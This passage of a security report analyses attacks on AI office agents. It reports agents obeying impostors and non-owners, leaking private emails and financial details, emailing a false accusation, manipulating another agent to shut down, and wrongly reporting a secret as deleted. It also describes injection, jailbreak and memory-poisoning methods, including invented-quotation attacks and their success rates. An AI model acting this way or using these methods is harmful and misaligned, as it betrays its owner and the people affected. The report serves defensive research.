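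Shapira and colleagues write in the main text that the files were deleted, but in a caption they write that Ash modified them and committed the changes. A commit saves a new version of a file and keeps the earlier ones, so Chris might have been able to restore the originals. Until then, the attacker would have controlled an agent with email and a command line.

The new channel lacked some of the information that had protected Ash in the first one.

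| Information | First channel | New private channel |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | "Chris" | "Chris" |
| Attacker's user ID | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The account's earlier name | In the conversation history | Missing |
| The earlier requests and Ash's suspicion of them | In the conversation history | Missing |
| A permanent record of the real Chris's ID | Apparently missing | Apparently missing |

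The last row is an inference from Shapira and colleagues' proposal to add the owner's user ID to the agent's system instructions. If Ash had no record of that ID, its first refusal may have depended on seeing one account under two names. A new account called Chris might then have succeeded even in the first channel, unless the real Chris had also posted there.

An impostor can also get more information from an agent in a private channel than in a shared one. OpenClaw keeps MEMORY.md out of group conversations, which protects the owner's notes from other people in the group. The rule only works if anyone who talks to the agent in private is the owner, so it doesn't protect the notes from an impostor in a private conversation.

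The method worked again after the two weeks had ended. Natalie Shapira, the lead researcher, impersonated Chris and told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named man was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She instructed it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because Moltbook had temporarily suspended the account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients of the email asked Shapira about it. Restoring Ash's files would not have undone this harm, because the accusation was already in other people's inboxes.

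Adding the owner's ID to the instructions would make it available in every channel. Shapira and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, because other services may not provide an equally stable ID. It is also weak in an agent like Ash, which can edit its own instructions, because an attacker who fools the agent once could get it to replace the owner's ID with the attacker's. A safer program would store the ID where the agent can't change it, and use ordinary code to compare it with the sender's ID before allowing any deletion or change of administrator. This check would still accept messages from someone who had stolen Chris's account.

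### A constitution that a stranger could edit

Another non-owner gained influence over Ash without impersonating anyone. He suggested that they write a "constitution" of rules for running the Discord server. They stored it as a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing text, which he could still edit. Ash saved a link to the page in its memory file and treated the page as a source of rules in later sessions.

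The non-owner then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own rules of behaviour. One required Ash to try to make other agents shut down, another required agents to talk in particular styles, such as pirate slang, and a third allowed Ash to send professional emails on request without asking for permission. The non-owner reminded Ash to check which day it was, and Ash followed the rules. It sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make Flux shut down, although Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux did so.

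He also added a table of banned members with invented offences. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including Shapira.

This attack differs from the memory poisoning in earlier sections because Ash's memory held only a link to a document that the attacker could change at any time, so the harmful text never had to enter memory. Checking the link when Ash saved it would have turned up only a harmless document. A later hash of the memory file would still have matched, because the link stayed the same. The attacker also didn't need Ash to install anything, whereas a malicious OpenClaw skill has to be installed.

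Ash had helped write the rules, so it had a plausible reason to return to the page. The link therefore didn't need to come with an instruction to revisit it, unlike the poison in *Zombie Agents*.

Saving the document's text instead of a link would have stopped the later edits from taking effect, and hashing the page itself would have revealed them. But neither measure controls who may write the rules. Ash had accepted its constitution from a non-owner, so even an exact copy of the first version would have given him influence over the server. The program should have required Chris's approval before taking instructions from any outside document, and again whenever that document changed.

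Ash also sent Jarvis the link without being told to, and explained what the constitution was for. The attacker could then potentially influence a second agent by editing the same page. Deleting the link from Ash's memory would have left Jarvis with its copy.

### Requests from people without authority

Most non-owners could get the agents' help without a false name or a planted document. Shapira asked Doug and Mira to run commands, list and move files, and disclose emails, and they carried out most of these requests. Many of the requests served no purpose for Andy. The agents generally complied unless a request looked harmful. Doug refused another non-owner's request to arrange a meeting with Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address in the refusal.

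Ash disclosed far more to a researcher who had a plausible complaint. He claimed that his emails to Ash had gone missing, blamed Ash for a breach of privacy and said he was running out of time. He then asked for a list of recent emails, supposedly so that he could find his own. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

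The researchers had put a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details in his emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed it when a non-owner asked for the whole email. A rule that checks requests for sensitive words would also have allowed the second request, which contained none.

An agent can ask the wrong person for confirmation. Shapira had told Ash a secret by email and later wanted the message deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It checked with Shapira twice first, but not with Chris, who owned the account. The reset removed Ash's access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret had been deleted, but it was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

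Non-owners could also add to the agents' memory. At Shapira's request, Doug and Mira each kept a file about their conversations with her and added to it after every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row with attachments of about 10 MB, until the mail server stopped working, and the agents didn't warn Andy.

### Guilt as a means of control

Ash made a real mistake when it published an account of its first week on Discord and Moltbook, naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, began to put pressure on Ash by complaining in the public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove Alex's name.

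Alex rejected the offer and kept demanding more. Ash showed Alex the document and then deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. It refused to reveal all of MEMORY.md but offered a record of what it had removed. It offered to delete the whole file but changed its mind, and Alex accused it of lying. When Alex told it to leave the server, Ash agreed.

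A second researcher caught Ash in an apparent contradiction. Ash had said its record of Alex was gone, but in a private conversation it still knew who Alex was. It had removed the names from its files, but the current session's context window still held the earlier messages. Ash explained this correctly, but the explanation sounded like an excuse, which gave Alex another reason to push Ash.

Ash then turned away people who had no part in the dispute. It couldn't stay silent, because every new message started another turn. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept replying when people wrote to it.

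The pressure worked only up to a point. Ash refused to delete all of MEMORY.md, even when Alex made forgiveness conditional on it. After repeatedly promising to leave for more than an hour, Ash dropped the plan at once when Chris said that the server belonged to Ash and that it could stay.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that training had made the model helpful and responsive to distress, and that Alex exploited this. They didn't test the explanation, for example by comparing models with different training. A developer can limit the damage without knowing the cause. Alex could reasonably ask Ash to remove a name from a public post, but it was up to Chris whether Ash deleted its memory or left his server. The program could have held those actions until he approved them.

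### Attacks that the agents refused

Some of the refusals came from Ash, the same agent that had accepted the false Chris. A researcher called Sam asked Ash to post a fake system update on Moltbook. The update contained text in Base64, an encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Agents that decoded and obeyed the text would have sent their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning about lost data. Ash decoded the text, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused to post the update.

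Sam then put similar instructions in an image of a note pinned to a corkboard. Ash read the note and rejected it as a variant of the earlier attack. Sam next sent text that imitated configuration commands, claimed the safety filters were off and asked for help starting a car without its key. Ash treated the commands as ordinary text and refused. It did the same with invented administrator tags and a role-play based on cartoon characters, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". In all, it refused more than 14 variations.

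These results are encouraging but cover a narrow kind of attack. Sam sent the material in conversation, so Ash didn't come across it in a document while working for Chris. Several versions also asked for something plainly harmful. The false Chris and the constitution's author gave Ash more ordinary reasons to cooperate, and the constitution began as a harmless document.

The number of refusals is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success. The chance of 14 failures in a row would be

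0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23

An attack that works one time in ten would fail 14 times in a row in almost a quarter of such tests. Sam's attempts also weren't independent, because Ash recognised the image partly by remembering the text version. The false Chris had succeeded by moving to a channel without that kind of history.

Refusals also occurred with other agents and tasks. In one test, the agent refused to send Shapira an email with a forged sender address, even though she described it as a technical challenge and a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed its owner's bank details, refused to change them when a non-owner claimed that the account number was wrong. The non-owner pointed out that Jarvis could access the mail server's files directly, but Jarvis continued to use only the email interface.

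A researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe him and asked Andy on Discord to confirm his identity. Andy did, and they considered the matter settled.

The two agents reached the right answer by a circular check. If someone had stolen Andy's Discord account, the thief would also have claimed to be Andy. The agents then cited each other's agreement, although both relied on that same account. When the researcher offered a photograph or answers to personal questions, Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." This was a good reason to refuse, but refusing would also have shut out the real Andy if he had lost his accounts. To handle both cases, Andy would have needed to arrange another way of proving his identity before anything went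 wrong.

In another case, Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used the same model and had the same owner, so one test of either agent would have been a poor guide to the other. Andy later reminded them to check their emails, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests from Shapira. The shared channel let Doug pass its warning to another agent, whereas Ash had not carried its suspicion of the false Chris even into its own next conversation.

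### How far the evidence goes

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example of each, and didn't estimate how often they do. They chose representative cases and didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner without success before one found the gap between channels, but the number of attempts is unknown. The attack behind the takeover could therefore work nearly every time or only rarely.

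The study gives no basis for ranking the models. Shapira and colleagues report the cross-channel attack only against Ash, so it isn't clear whether an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted the false name. The agents also had different owners, tasks and attackers.

OpenClaw was immature software at the time. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, memory carried over unreliably between sessions, and the researchers upgraded the program during the study. The published accounts also disagree about how long one exchange lasted. In the paper, two agents that a non-owner had told to answer each other kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, while the project's website, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), puts the length at about one hour. Wendler had Claude Code build the site from the paper and the agents' logs. Readers can inspect the logs there, but the two figures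 remain unreconciled.

Tangermann noted in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* (March 2026) that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Nobody appears to have published a replication by October 2026. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a May 2026 survey, cites the study along with later work on attacking and defending OpenClaw. A useful replication would repeat the display-name attack in many new channels, with several models, and report every attempt.

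In the newspaper-style column *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, Boran (2026) asks readers to focus on guardrails instead of dystopian stories. The cases support her emphasis, since people set up the attacks and the agents had no hidden plan. But "bad at following instructions" doesn't describe the takeover well, because Ash closely followed instructions that came from the wrong person.

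OpenClaw's maintainers objected that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, that the researchers had exposed it to a group and to Moltbook, and that the study included no comparison with similar products. This account comes from *The Premise* on OpenClaw Report, an unofficial site that sides with the maintainers. In a revised web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues concede part of the objection, writing that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. They also removed default limits on the command line.

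The objection is a good reason not to treat the study as a test of OpenClaw used as its makers intended. The study also didn't compare OpenClaw with its rivals, so OpenClaw may be no worse than they are. Neither point changes what happened once a non-owner could reach the agent, and even an assistant with one user may have to read what other people write. On Discord, Dana's firm could follow the recommendation by keeping suppliers and contractors out of the assistant's channels, but her mailbox has to accept messages from people she doesn't know.

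## Borrowed credentials and delegated authority

Checking a permanent user ID would have exposed the false Chris, because the ID shows who sent a message. But an agent also has to know whom it is acting for and what it may do for that person, and a system that identifies every sender correctly can still get these wrong.

Suppose Northgate's real account manager emails Dana, and the mail server confirms that the message is genuine. The manager asks for the drawings of every current project so that Northgate can plan its stock. If the assistant sends them, it has identified the sender correctly but acted for Northgate instead of Dana. Or suppose Dana asks the assistant to send Northgate the drawings for one house extension, and it sends the whole project folder, including the client's contract. It has correctly identified who is asking and whom it works for, but it has shared more than Dana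 authorised.

An agent sometimes acts when no user has asked it to. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user and should be limited by that user's permissions from agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event. If Dana's assistant sorts her mail at six every morning, she has made no request that day, so its authority has to come from a standing rule.

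### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there.

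Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own permission, rather than to a faulty part. The compiler couldn't specify which authority it was using for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A check for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and a ban on writing to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two sources of authority, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds.

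Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, so knowing the file's name would not help them.

The same thing can happen when an assistant reads a stranger's email while logged in as its user.

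| Hardy's compiler | Dana's assistant |
|---|---|
| A user runs the compiler. | A stranger emails Dana. |
| The user supplies the name of the billing file. | The email asks for the payroll folder. |
| The compiler may write to the system directory. | The assistant has Dana's login for the shared drive. |
| The operating system checks the compiler's permission. | The file server checks Dana's permission. |
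| The compiler overwrites the billing records. | The assistant sends the payroll data to the stranger. |

The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. A programmer could mark which authority each line of the compiler's code should use, but a model composes each tool call from everything in its context window. If the model also chose whose authority to use, the stranger's email could influence the choice. The program therefore has to limit the assistant's authority before the model reads the email. When Dana asks for a summary of the weekend's messages, the program could grant only the right to read her inbox.

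People often lend a whole login because lending less is inconvenient. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, gives the example of Bob, who can read a file that belongs to Alice and wants to let Carol read it too. If only Alice can change the list of permitted users, Bob will probably share his own login with Carol rather than wait for Alice. An assistant with Dana's password has likewise been lent a whole login.

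### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a flaw that let an outsider impersonate any user of a customer's system and run its AI agents. ServiceNow published the flaw as CVE-2025-12420 the following January.

ServiceNow's chatbot can receive messages from outside services such as Slack. A secret, which works like a password, shows that a message comes from an approved service, and the platform then links the person using that service to a ServiceNow account. For a new group of connections meant for AI agents, ServiceNow shipped the same secret to every customer, and the linking step needed only an email address. Anyone who knew the secret could supply an administrator's address, and the platform would treat them as that administrator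 without requiring a password or second login factor.

By itself, the impersonation had limited uses. Costello could send a message to a human support worker under a trusted name, but the replies went to an address he didn't control. He then found an internal route that could run any active AI agent the impersonated user had permission to use, even if the customer had never connected that agent to a chat channel. ServiceNow had included an example agent with the product, and this agent could create records in any table of the database. Costello got it to create a user account and give the account the administrator role. He then set a password through the normal reset page and logged in.

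The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the question, but he could wait a few seconds and approve the change under the same false identity. Human approval adds no protection if an impostor can supply it through the channel they have already compromised. For large payments, Dana's program should ask for approval somewhere that email and chat messages can't reach, such as an app with its own login.

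Within a week of the report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow changed the shared credentials and removed the example agent. Customers who ran their own copies had to install an update. ServiceNow's entry in the public vulnerability database, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and confirms that an outsider could do anything the impersonated user was allowed to do. The entry doesn't explain the mechanism, so the detailed steps rest on Costello's account. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

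AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but it also sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. The main mistakes, a shared password and a weak identity check, are much older than AI agents. The platform had already identified Costello to the agent as an administrator, so he didn't have to deceive a language model. But the agents changed how much damage an impostor could do. In TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, Costello warns that the potential damage grows with the number of powerful agents a company builds. He recommends switching off unused agents, so that an impostor has fewer to use, and requiring a second login factor when the platform links accounts. The second login factor would have stopped the impersonation.

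A separate weakness in ServiceNow's agents didn't require impersonation. CyberScoop describes tests in which AppOmni's researchers, acting as users with few privileges, put instructions in a data field. When a more privileged user's agent read the field, it recruited more powerful agents to carry out the instructions. Even if the platform correctly identified who wrote the text and whose agent read it, the writer could still use the other user's authority, as in Hardy's story. The attack worked with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection turned on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as designed, and it updated its documentation.

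### A token that names both user and agent

A token is a piece of data that a program presents with a request to prove what it may do. The service that issues the token can sign it, so that other services can detect any alteration. A delegated token for an agent names both the user and the agent, and it states what the agent may do, where and for how long. When Dana asks for the Northgate order, the program could obtain a token with these contents to look up the quantities:

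| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | Dana |
| Agent | Dana's office assistant |
| Accepted by | The firm's file server only |
| Permission | Read the folder for the house extension |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

The permission should cover only what Dana may do, the assistant may do and the task requires:

token = Dana's permissions ∩ the assistant's permissions ∩ the task's needs

The symbol ∩ means what the sets have in common. If Dana may open 40 folders, the firm has approved the assistant for 12 of those, and the order needs one of the 12, the token covers only that folder.

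A simpler arrangement is a shared service account, a single login that the assistant uses for every employee. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email while preparing the order and then requests the payroll folder from the file server. The table compares what happens with each kind of credential.

| | Shared service account | Dana's own login | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the request | "Office assistant" | Dana | Dana's assistant, acting for Dana |
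| Server's decision | Opens the folder, because the account covers the whole drive | Opens the folder, because Dana may read it | Refuses |
| What the log shows | The assistant opened the folder for an unknown person | Dana opened the folder | The assistant tried to open the folder while acting for Dana |
| What a thief could use | The whole drive, until someone changes the password | Everything Dana can open, until she changes her password | One folder, for at most ten minutes |

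The token doesn't show what prompted the request. The program also has to set the token's permissions before the assistant reads any outside text, or the stranger's email could lead the model to ask for a token that covers payroll. If the assistant has a second token for sending mail, it can still send the order to a false address it finds in memory. A token limited to approved recipients would prevent this, provided the list doesn't come from the same memory.

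NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes that firms can already issue narrow tokens that only one service will accept, but that modern authorisation systems don't automatically prevent overly broad access. The Model Context Protocol, for example, relies on the OAuth 2.0 standard for authorisation but doesn't cover how a firm stores agents' credentials, manages them over time or limits them before issuing them, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Dana's firm could follow the protocol correctly and still give a calendar tool access to her whole mailbox.

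### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

That month, another part of NIST proposed a project on agent identity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to link its identity to a person's. It also asks how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, which is why a token's permissions are hard to set in advance. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* summarises the premise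 that firms should treat agents as identifiable entities, not as anonymous automation under shared credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists several existing standards the project would build on, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in.

In a March submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops OpenID Connect, was cautious about how ready these standards are. It described a mismatch between the detailed control that people and agents expect and the identity systems that organisations have put in place.

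In August, NIST also published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). On 27 October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten principles.

Under NIST's principles, each agent has its own identity, which a firm can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, people become involved when the risk is higher, and the agent can't alter the record of its actions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own. To prevent confused-deputy attacks, NIST combines delegation and least privilege with access rules that are separate from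 the agent's decisions and always give the same answer to the same request.

NIST had not produced a finished standard for agent identity by then. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It still has to demonstrate the principles in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example systems. A small firm can already use the principles to question a supplier, for example by asking whether the assistant has its own identity or logs in as Dana.

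### False claims of permission

Even a well-designed token leaves the agent some choices, which a message can influence without giving an order. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that believed every such statement would pay false claims, but ignoring them all would mean refusing genuine ones.

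Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse the problem using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's results to her doctor but not to her employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. The attacker supplies a false detail, such as a permission that nobody gave, that would make the action appropriate if the detail were true.

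One test of filters used 4,200 generated pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart. The score is the probability that a filter rates a random email with the claim as riskier than a random email without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The filters check for signs of injected commands, and these emails had none. A filter that reads only the email also has no way to check what the user has authorised.

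The researchers then gave the emails to an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Even when the user had asked only for a summary or something similar, the agent replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it, so the claim added only about four percentage points. This is better evidence that the model ignored the limits of the user's request than that the claim deceived it. The agent also had instructions not to ask the user before sending, which removed an obvious safeguard.

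An attack that adapted to the agent's responses gives stronger evidence of deception. The target ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases with the original emails. The same model, acting as the attacker, rewrote the emails for 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts at each. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first attempt worked 61.4% of the time. The most common method was to quote an invented earlier message from the user in the email thread, which the agent then mistook for the user's own words.

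The best of these emails also worked without further changes on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). The attacker had read the target's system prompt, which a stranger emailing Dana would probably not have done.

Agents also exceeded their authority when nobody was trying to deceive them. In 100 email threads, a colleague asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude never contacted the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of cases.

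Past examples of legitimate requests also helped, but unevenly across models. In a separate test with 300 scenarios, the examples reduced the share of out-of-scope requests that Claude carried out from 29.9% to 7.0%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro still carried out about 24%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes those early examples could teach the agent to accept wider limits, as in slow drift.

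### Ranking instructions by source

Another approach is to train a model to rank the text it reads by source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, then tool results, so the model should follow Dana's instruction over a conflicting one in a stranger's email. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to give tool output less weight. The training uses pairs of responses to the same input and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one.

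Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared SecAlign with the original Llama on 4,300 emails containing injections written by people. Both models had to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither sent an unauthorised email, so the test couldn't show any improvement in resistance, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Training a model to disregard hostile text may also make it less likely to report that text.

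SecAlign also did worse on the paired emails. When the user had not authorised a reply, it sent one to 88.2% of the emails with the false claim and 85.1% of those without. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have targeted the wording of typical injections, or relied on the assumption, contrary to their system prompt, that the agent should never act on outside text. They tested only one model trained this way, so the result doesn't show that ranking generally backfires.

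A model can correctly rank Dana's words above a supplier's and still be misled by an invented quotation from her in the supplier's email. To avoid this, it would have to rank text by how it arrived, treating everything in an email as email, including quotations. Text from long-term memory would also need a record of its source, or the model would rank a stranger's sentence as the assistant's own note.

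### Permissions enforced outside the model

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose that an agent receives exactly the same information in two situations, but the claimed permission is genuine in one and false in the other. It must act with the same probability, p, in both:

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

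An agent that acts on 10% of such messages will block 90% of the genuine ones. The proof applies only when the agent can't check anything that would distinguish the two situations, and it doesn't show that every system has such a pair. The proof therefore doesn't establish the "may always" in the paper's title, which is a prediction about autonomous agents.

Designs that enforce permissions outside the model can often avoid the choice. In the attacks with invented quotations, the user had not authorised any reply. If the program had given the agent a token for reading mail but not for sending it, those replies would have failed, however convincing the quotation. When a task does require sending, ordinary code can check some of the claims. A quotation attributed to Dana should match a message in her sent mail, and a travel approval should appear in the expenses system.

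Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can resolve particular cases, but they object that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each check covers only some of them. Strict limits also block useful work. If Dana tells the assistant to deal with suppliers while she is on holiday, it needs permission to send mail, and no list written in advance will cover every promise it might make. The assistant could ask her about the unclear cases, but that would interrupt her holiday.

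The two positions are closer than the paper's title suggests, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose that a model should judge the context while a separate system verifies claims. The two sides still disagree about how much of an agent's work such checks can cover. The paper's experiments can't settle this, because every agent in the email attacks had permission to send emails throughout.

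## A worked threat model for an office assistant

Suppose Dana's firm now lets her assistant prepare payments as well as handle mail. The system, dates and amounts are all invented, but researchers have demonstrated similar weaknesses in real software.

The assistant reads Dana's mailbox and keeps notes on suppliers, including their contacts, delivery days and bank details. Once a month, a scheduled job condenses the notes into a summary for each supplier. The assistant also uses one outside tool, connected over MCP, to read the amount and due date from invoices. When a payment is due, the assistant fills in the form and Dana approves the payment in the bank's app.

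### Assets, people and boundaries

The assets are the firm's money, its correspondence and drawings, the power to write in Dana's name, and the supplier notes. The assistant has two principals, Dana and the developer. It may use information from Northgate or from the tool's supplier, but neither has the right to give it instructions.

The threat model covers three adversaries, all outsiders:

- An impostor knows Dana's email address and the name of one of her suppliers.
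- A thief has taken over a supplier's real mailbox, so the thief's messages pass any check of the sender.
- An attacker controls the invoice tool, through its supplier or a malicious update.

The threat model leaves out dishonest employees and anyone who already has Dana's bank login. The adversaries' text can enter through emails, attachments, the tool's description and the tool's results. This text crosses one trust boundary when it enters the context window and another when a later session reads it from memory. The last boundary is between the assistant and the bank.

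| Store | Who can write to it | Who reads it | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone with Dana's address | Dana, the assistant | Replies, notes, payments |
| Supplier notes | The assistant, using text from senders and the tool | Later sessions, the monthly job | Orders, payments |
| Supplier summaries | The monthly job, using the notes | Later sessions | Orders, payments |
| Tool description and results | The tool's supplier, and whoever wrote the invoice | Sessions that use the tool | Notes, payments |
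| System prompt and settings | The developer | Every session | Everything the assistant does |
| Activity log | The program that runs the assistant | Investigators | Nothing the assistant does |

### The attack from day 0 to day 45

On day 0, an impostor posing as Northgate emails a new account number. The assistant saves the number in its notes with a reference to the email. On day 20, the monthly job merges this note with two genuine ones, about delivery days and a contact, into a summary that lists no sources. On day 45, a genuine Northgate invoice for $8,400 falls due. The tool reads the amount correctly, and the assistant takes the account number from the summary. Dana sees a supplier she knows and an amount she expected, so she approves the payment.

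| Day | Step | Control that could stop the attack there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The email arrives | A check of the sender's domain, unless the attacker has Northgate's real mailbox |
| 0 | The assistant saves the number | A hold on new bank details until Dana has phoned Northgate on a number she already had |
| 20 | The job writes the summary | A trust label that the summary inherits from its least trusted source |
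| 45 | The program retrieves the summary | A rule that payment tasks can't use untrusted entries |
| 45 | The assistant fills in the form | A list of approved accounts, which the assistant can't edit |
| 45 | Dana approves the payment | A screen that shows the old account, the new one and the email it came from |

Some software can already hold new entries back. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for agent memory in which an entry can stay hidden from retrieval until a person approves it. The option is off by default, so Dana's developer would have to switch it on for bank details.

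The rule for day 20 comes from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026). Because a summary takes the lowest trust level among its sources, rewording a stranger's claim can't give it more authority. The claim's trust level can rise only if enough independent trusted parties confirm it or the user authorises the particular action. The paper proves that the rule holds in all 3,270 states of a formal model, which is much simpler than an office assistant. The main remaining risk is a trusted tool that an attacker has taken over. If Dana's developer marked the invoice tool as trusted, the tool's supplier could insert a false account number on day 45 without using the assistant's memory.

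*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records which source supplied each argument of a tool call, and treats an argument as hostile if it can't identify the source. This rule would reject an account number of unknown source in the payment form. The developer would have to make sure that "memory" doesn't count as a source in itself.

### How long to keep the logs

The firm deletes its activity logs after 30 days. On day 45, the logs go back only to day 15, so they contain the monthly job but not the session that read the email. An investigator could find out that the account number came from the summary, but not who supplied it. Dana might not notice anything until Northgate phones about its unpaid invoice on, say, day 75. By then, the firm would have deleted the record of the monthly job too.

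Log retention has to cover the delay before the harm, the time until someone notices, and the investigation. If the investigation takes 20 days, that makes

45 + 30 + 20 = 95 days

No experiment has established a maximum delay between an agent storing a harmful memory and acting on it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores a supplier's temporary payment instruction, loses its expiry date, and uses it 44 days later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an agent reads one malicious email, and the attack takes effect only when the user raises a sensitive topic. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was still high after 100 unrelated sessions, the longest gap tested.

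The firm should therefore keep each record of a memory write until 50 days after the note and everything derived from it have left memory, rather than for a fixed period. The 50 days allow time for discovery and investigation. If the assistant writes 40 notes a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, a year of records takes about 29 megabytes. Full session logs are much larger and contain clients' correspondence, so the firm may have good reason to delete them sooner.

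Each retrieval needs a log entry as well. These entries help investigators but work poorly as an alarm. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* tested an alarm that goes off when an agent reads its memory and then sends something. Between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions triggered it. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. An alternative that checked recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses.

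### Tracing the payment back to the email

In May 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, proposed a way to turn such records into a graph that an investigator can search. They call it Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. The graph is

B = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges between them, and α the attributes attached to nodes and edges. Some nodes are lasting parts of the system, such as the model, its tools and its long-term memory. Others are events in one run, such as an outside input, a decision or an action. Edges record, for example, that an action wrote to memory or that a context window read from it. Attributes include the source, the time, the trust level and whether a user confirmed the action.

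An audit has four steps, which would work as follows for Dana's payment:

1. **Locate the entry.** The investigator starts from the payment on day 45 and picks out the account number.
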